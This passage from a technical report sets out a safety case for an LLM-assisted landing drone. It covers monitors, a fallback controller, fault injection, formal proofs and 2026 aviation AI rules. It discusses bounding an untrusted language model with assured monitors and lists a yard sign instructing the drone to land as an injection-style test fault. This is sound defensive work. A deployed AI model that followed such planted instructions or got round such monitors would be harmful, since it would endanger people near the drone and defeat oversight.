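The design below is based on the evidence so far. MPC keeps a fixed minimum distance from everything the depth camera detects. The language model can make the system more cautious but not less, and a separate monitor can hand control to a simple backup.

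| Claim | Evidence | Proved or tested |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flies only in stated conditions | Checks of wind, light and the surveyed yard before take-off | Logic proved, sensors tested |
| The language model can send only permitted decisions | Analysis of the program that reads its answers | Proved |
| The controller always has a valid plan | Recursive feasibility with bounded wind and position errors | Proved, with the bounds tested |
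| The backup reaches a safe hover | Analysis of braking and climbing, then flights | Proved for the model of motion, tested on the drone |
| The sensors detect and locate people well enough | Recordings from new yards with known positions | Tested only |
| The backup starts within a fixed time | Timing analysis of the flight computer | Proved if the analysis covers the hardware, otherwise tested |
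| Faults lead to the planned response | Fault injection | Tested only |
| The language model notices unusual hazards | Scenes that experts have judged | Tested only |
| The results still apply after a change | Version records and repeated tests | A procedure, checked by audit |

The company might limit operating conditions to daylight, light wind and surveyed yards without overhead wires. Excluding a hazard is much easier than proving that the drone can handle it, but only if someone can check that the hazard is still absent, since a yard surveyed in May may have a washing line by July.

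The language model may request more clearance, another surveyed site, a hover or a return home. It may not delete an obstacle, reduce the minimum clearance or extend its own deadline. A request for more clearance must still pass the check for a valid plan.

The proofs for the controller and its backup depend on measured quantities. If the controller allows for gusts that push the drone up to 0.3 metres off its path, flights in the strongest permitted wind must show that the drone stays within 0.3 metres of its path. The backup makes the drone climb back the way it came down, because that space was clear a moment ago and hovering at head height is not safe.

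*Perception.* The tests must report how often the sensors miss people as well as how accurately they locate the people they find.

*Delay.* If the monitor and backup react within 0.2 seconds, a drone that is descending at 1 metre per second and can accelerate upward at 2 metres per second squared stops descending after 0.7 seconds. It needs another second to climb 1 metre. In those 1.7 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.4 metres, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 5.1 metres. A monitor that detects people only within 3 metres of the pad would react in time for the walker but not for the runner. The language model's response time does not affect this calculation.

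Engineers should run fault injection tests, in which they write down the correct response to each fault and then deliberately cause it. The faults should include late, missing and malformed answers from the language model, a blocked depth camera, a frozen image, a jump in the estimated position and a solver that finds no plan. They should also include correctly formatted but wrong answers, and a sign in the yard that instructs the drone to land. Some tests must combine faults, because a gust that shakes the camera may also push the drone off course. People who did not build the system should write some of the tests.

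The drone should be tested in stages, first in simulation, then in a netted cage, then in an open field with moving manikins, and then in a few customers' yards with a safety pilot. Each stage needs a stopping rule, such as halting tests after any unexplained near miss. If someone enters the landing area in one delivery out of 100, the drone's protection may fail in at most one such intrusion out of 10,000 to keep failures to one per million deliveries. Showing this directly takes about 30,000 staged intrusions without a failure. Two protections that each fail less than once in 100 intrusions would need only about 300 trials each, but engineers may multiply the two failure rates only if the protections fail independently.

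Replacing the language model, prompt, camera or flight computer should require repeating every test that depended on the old one. Deployment in a new region or season should require the same, since a detector that worked in yards in summer may do badly in snow.

This safety case still does not fully cover the burning pad. The depth camera measures a flat surface, so the backup does not act, and protection depends on the language model, for which there is only test evidence. The company could fit a heat sensor, or show that fires on pads are rare and unlikely to hurt anyone. It can do neither in advance for a hazard that nobody has listed. The company can reasonably claim that the language model reduces the risk from such hazards, but it cannot yet say by how much.

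### What software proofs can add

A mathematical proof about the controller does not show that the code that implements it is correct. Formal verification proves that the code satisfies a precise specification, and a separate program checks the proof. Formal verification used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Language models can now help write such proofs, which reduces the work. Engineers don't have to trust the model for this, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whether a person or a model wrote it.

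Several of the landing drone's programs are small enough for formal proof. Engineers could prove that the answer parser rejects every option not on the list, that no message from the language model can change the minimum clearance, and that the timer always starts the fallback. Trying to prove that every command passes both the altitude check and the fence check would probably have exposed the faulty ceiling check in the drone server.

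A proof covers only what the specification states. If an engineer enters the fence in feet and the program reads metres, the verified program will still enforce the wrong fence. A proof about one program also does not cover the autopilot, the sensors or any command that reaches the motors by another route. In 13 failed flights on PX4, the server accepted a plan and reported that the mission had started, but the drone did not fly it. The researchers had not found the cause, and a proof about the server alone might not reveal it.

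Software verification cannot show that a language model understands what is happening in a yard. Engineers can specify that a program must never send an altitude below zero, but no one has written a specification for "recognizes every danger to a child" that a proof checker could use.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

Regulators usually approve a small drone for a particular operation instead of certifying it as they would an airliner. Europe's accepted method is the specific operations risk assessment, or SORA, which assigns the operation one of six assurance levels. At the top two levels, under EASA's *AMC GM to Part-UAS Issue 1 Amendment 3*, the agency must verify key design evidence, including evidence for the system that keeps the drone inside its permitted volume. A geofence can support that part of the safety case regardless of which language model supplies the high-level decisions.

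ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) fits the third view most closely. It describes how designers can use a function they cannot assure by conventional methods if they surround it with assured components. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. The standard is also meant to let companies upgrade the unassured function after approval with few changes to the approval.

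Under F3269, assured components may not rely directly on unassured data, so the monitor would have to check a language model's report that the pad is clear before relying on it. ASTM also defines the system's coverage as the conditions in which the monitor and the recovery function both work. A burning pad is outside that coverage unless an assured sensor can detect the fire.

Guidance on machine learning itself is less settled. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications, which cover AI that assists or cooperates with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that as of September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal for individual areas of aviation would follow. A drone that lands with nobody supervising it probably belongs to a higher level, advanced automation, which EASA (2026) includes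 in a draft concept paper released in June and open for comment until August.

According to *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, the draft treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user cannot control how its developer designed it. Such a model may be used only up to assurance level D, the lowest level that carries any objectives, and may not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. The draft is not binding, but if the final version keeps this rule, a company could use a language model to choose between two safe lawns but could not rely on it to keep the drone away from a child.

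The first aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still a draft in November 2026. ELISA's workshop slides, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), give the end of the year as the planned publication date. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to accept compliance with the standard as compliance with the coming European rules. But the standard's first issue covers only supervised learning in models that do not change in service. EASA's related development process assumes that the developer controls the training, which a drone company using someone else's language model does not.

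US guidance is no further along. *Technical Discipline*, a page from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, acknowledges that conventional design assurance is not enough for systems that learn. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires the technology to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, but does not give applicants a test they can pass. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026 on research from 2021 to 2024, examined runtime assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes.

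ISO/PAS 8800 has covered AI in road vehicles since 2024, and ELISA lists ISO 22440, a broader standard on AI and functional safety, as a draft. Robots have older standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. These older standards deal with familiar machine hazards, such as unsafe contact and failure to stop, so they fit the controller and the backup better than they fit a language model.

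An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under one group of safety laws. Aviation law is not in that group. Article 108 of the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA intends its proposed specifications to put the requirements into practice. A drone company therefore cannot treat August 2028 as its deadline and has to follow the aviation rules as they develop.

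Ground robots are now in a similar position. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act where only some provisions apply directly. The European Commission must write the remaining requirements into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves workers without guaranteed AI safeguards for two years. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognize a colleague and keeps no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Such a record would also help explain an accident in a yard.

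None of these documents settles how many yards a language model must be tested in, or how a company can show that those yards represent the ones where the model will be used. They also don't establish how much a provider's model can change before old results become invalid, or how much credit a safety case may give to a warning that is usually right. EASA's draft comes closest to answering the last question, by allowing almost no credit. This rule is defensible for a component whose error rate nobody can bound, but it gives designers no way to earn more credit as the models improve.
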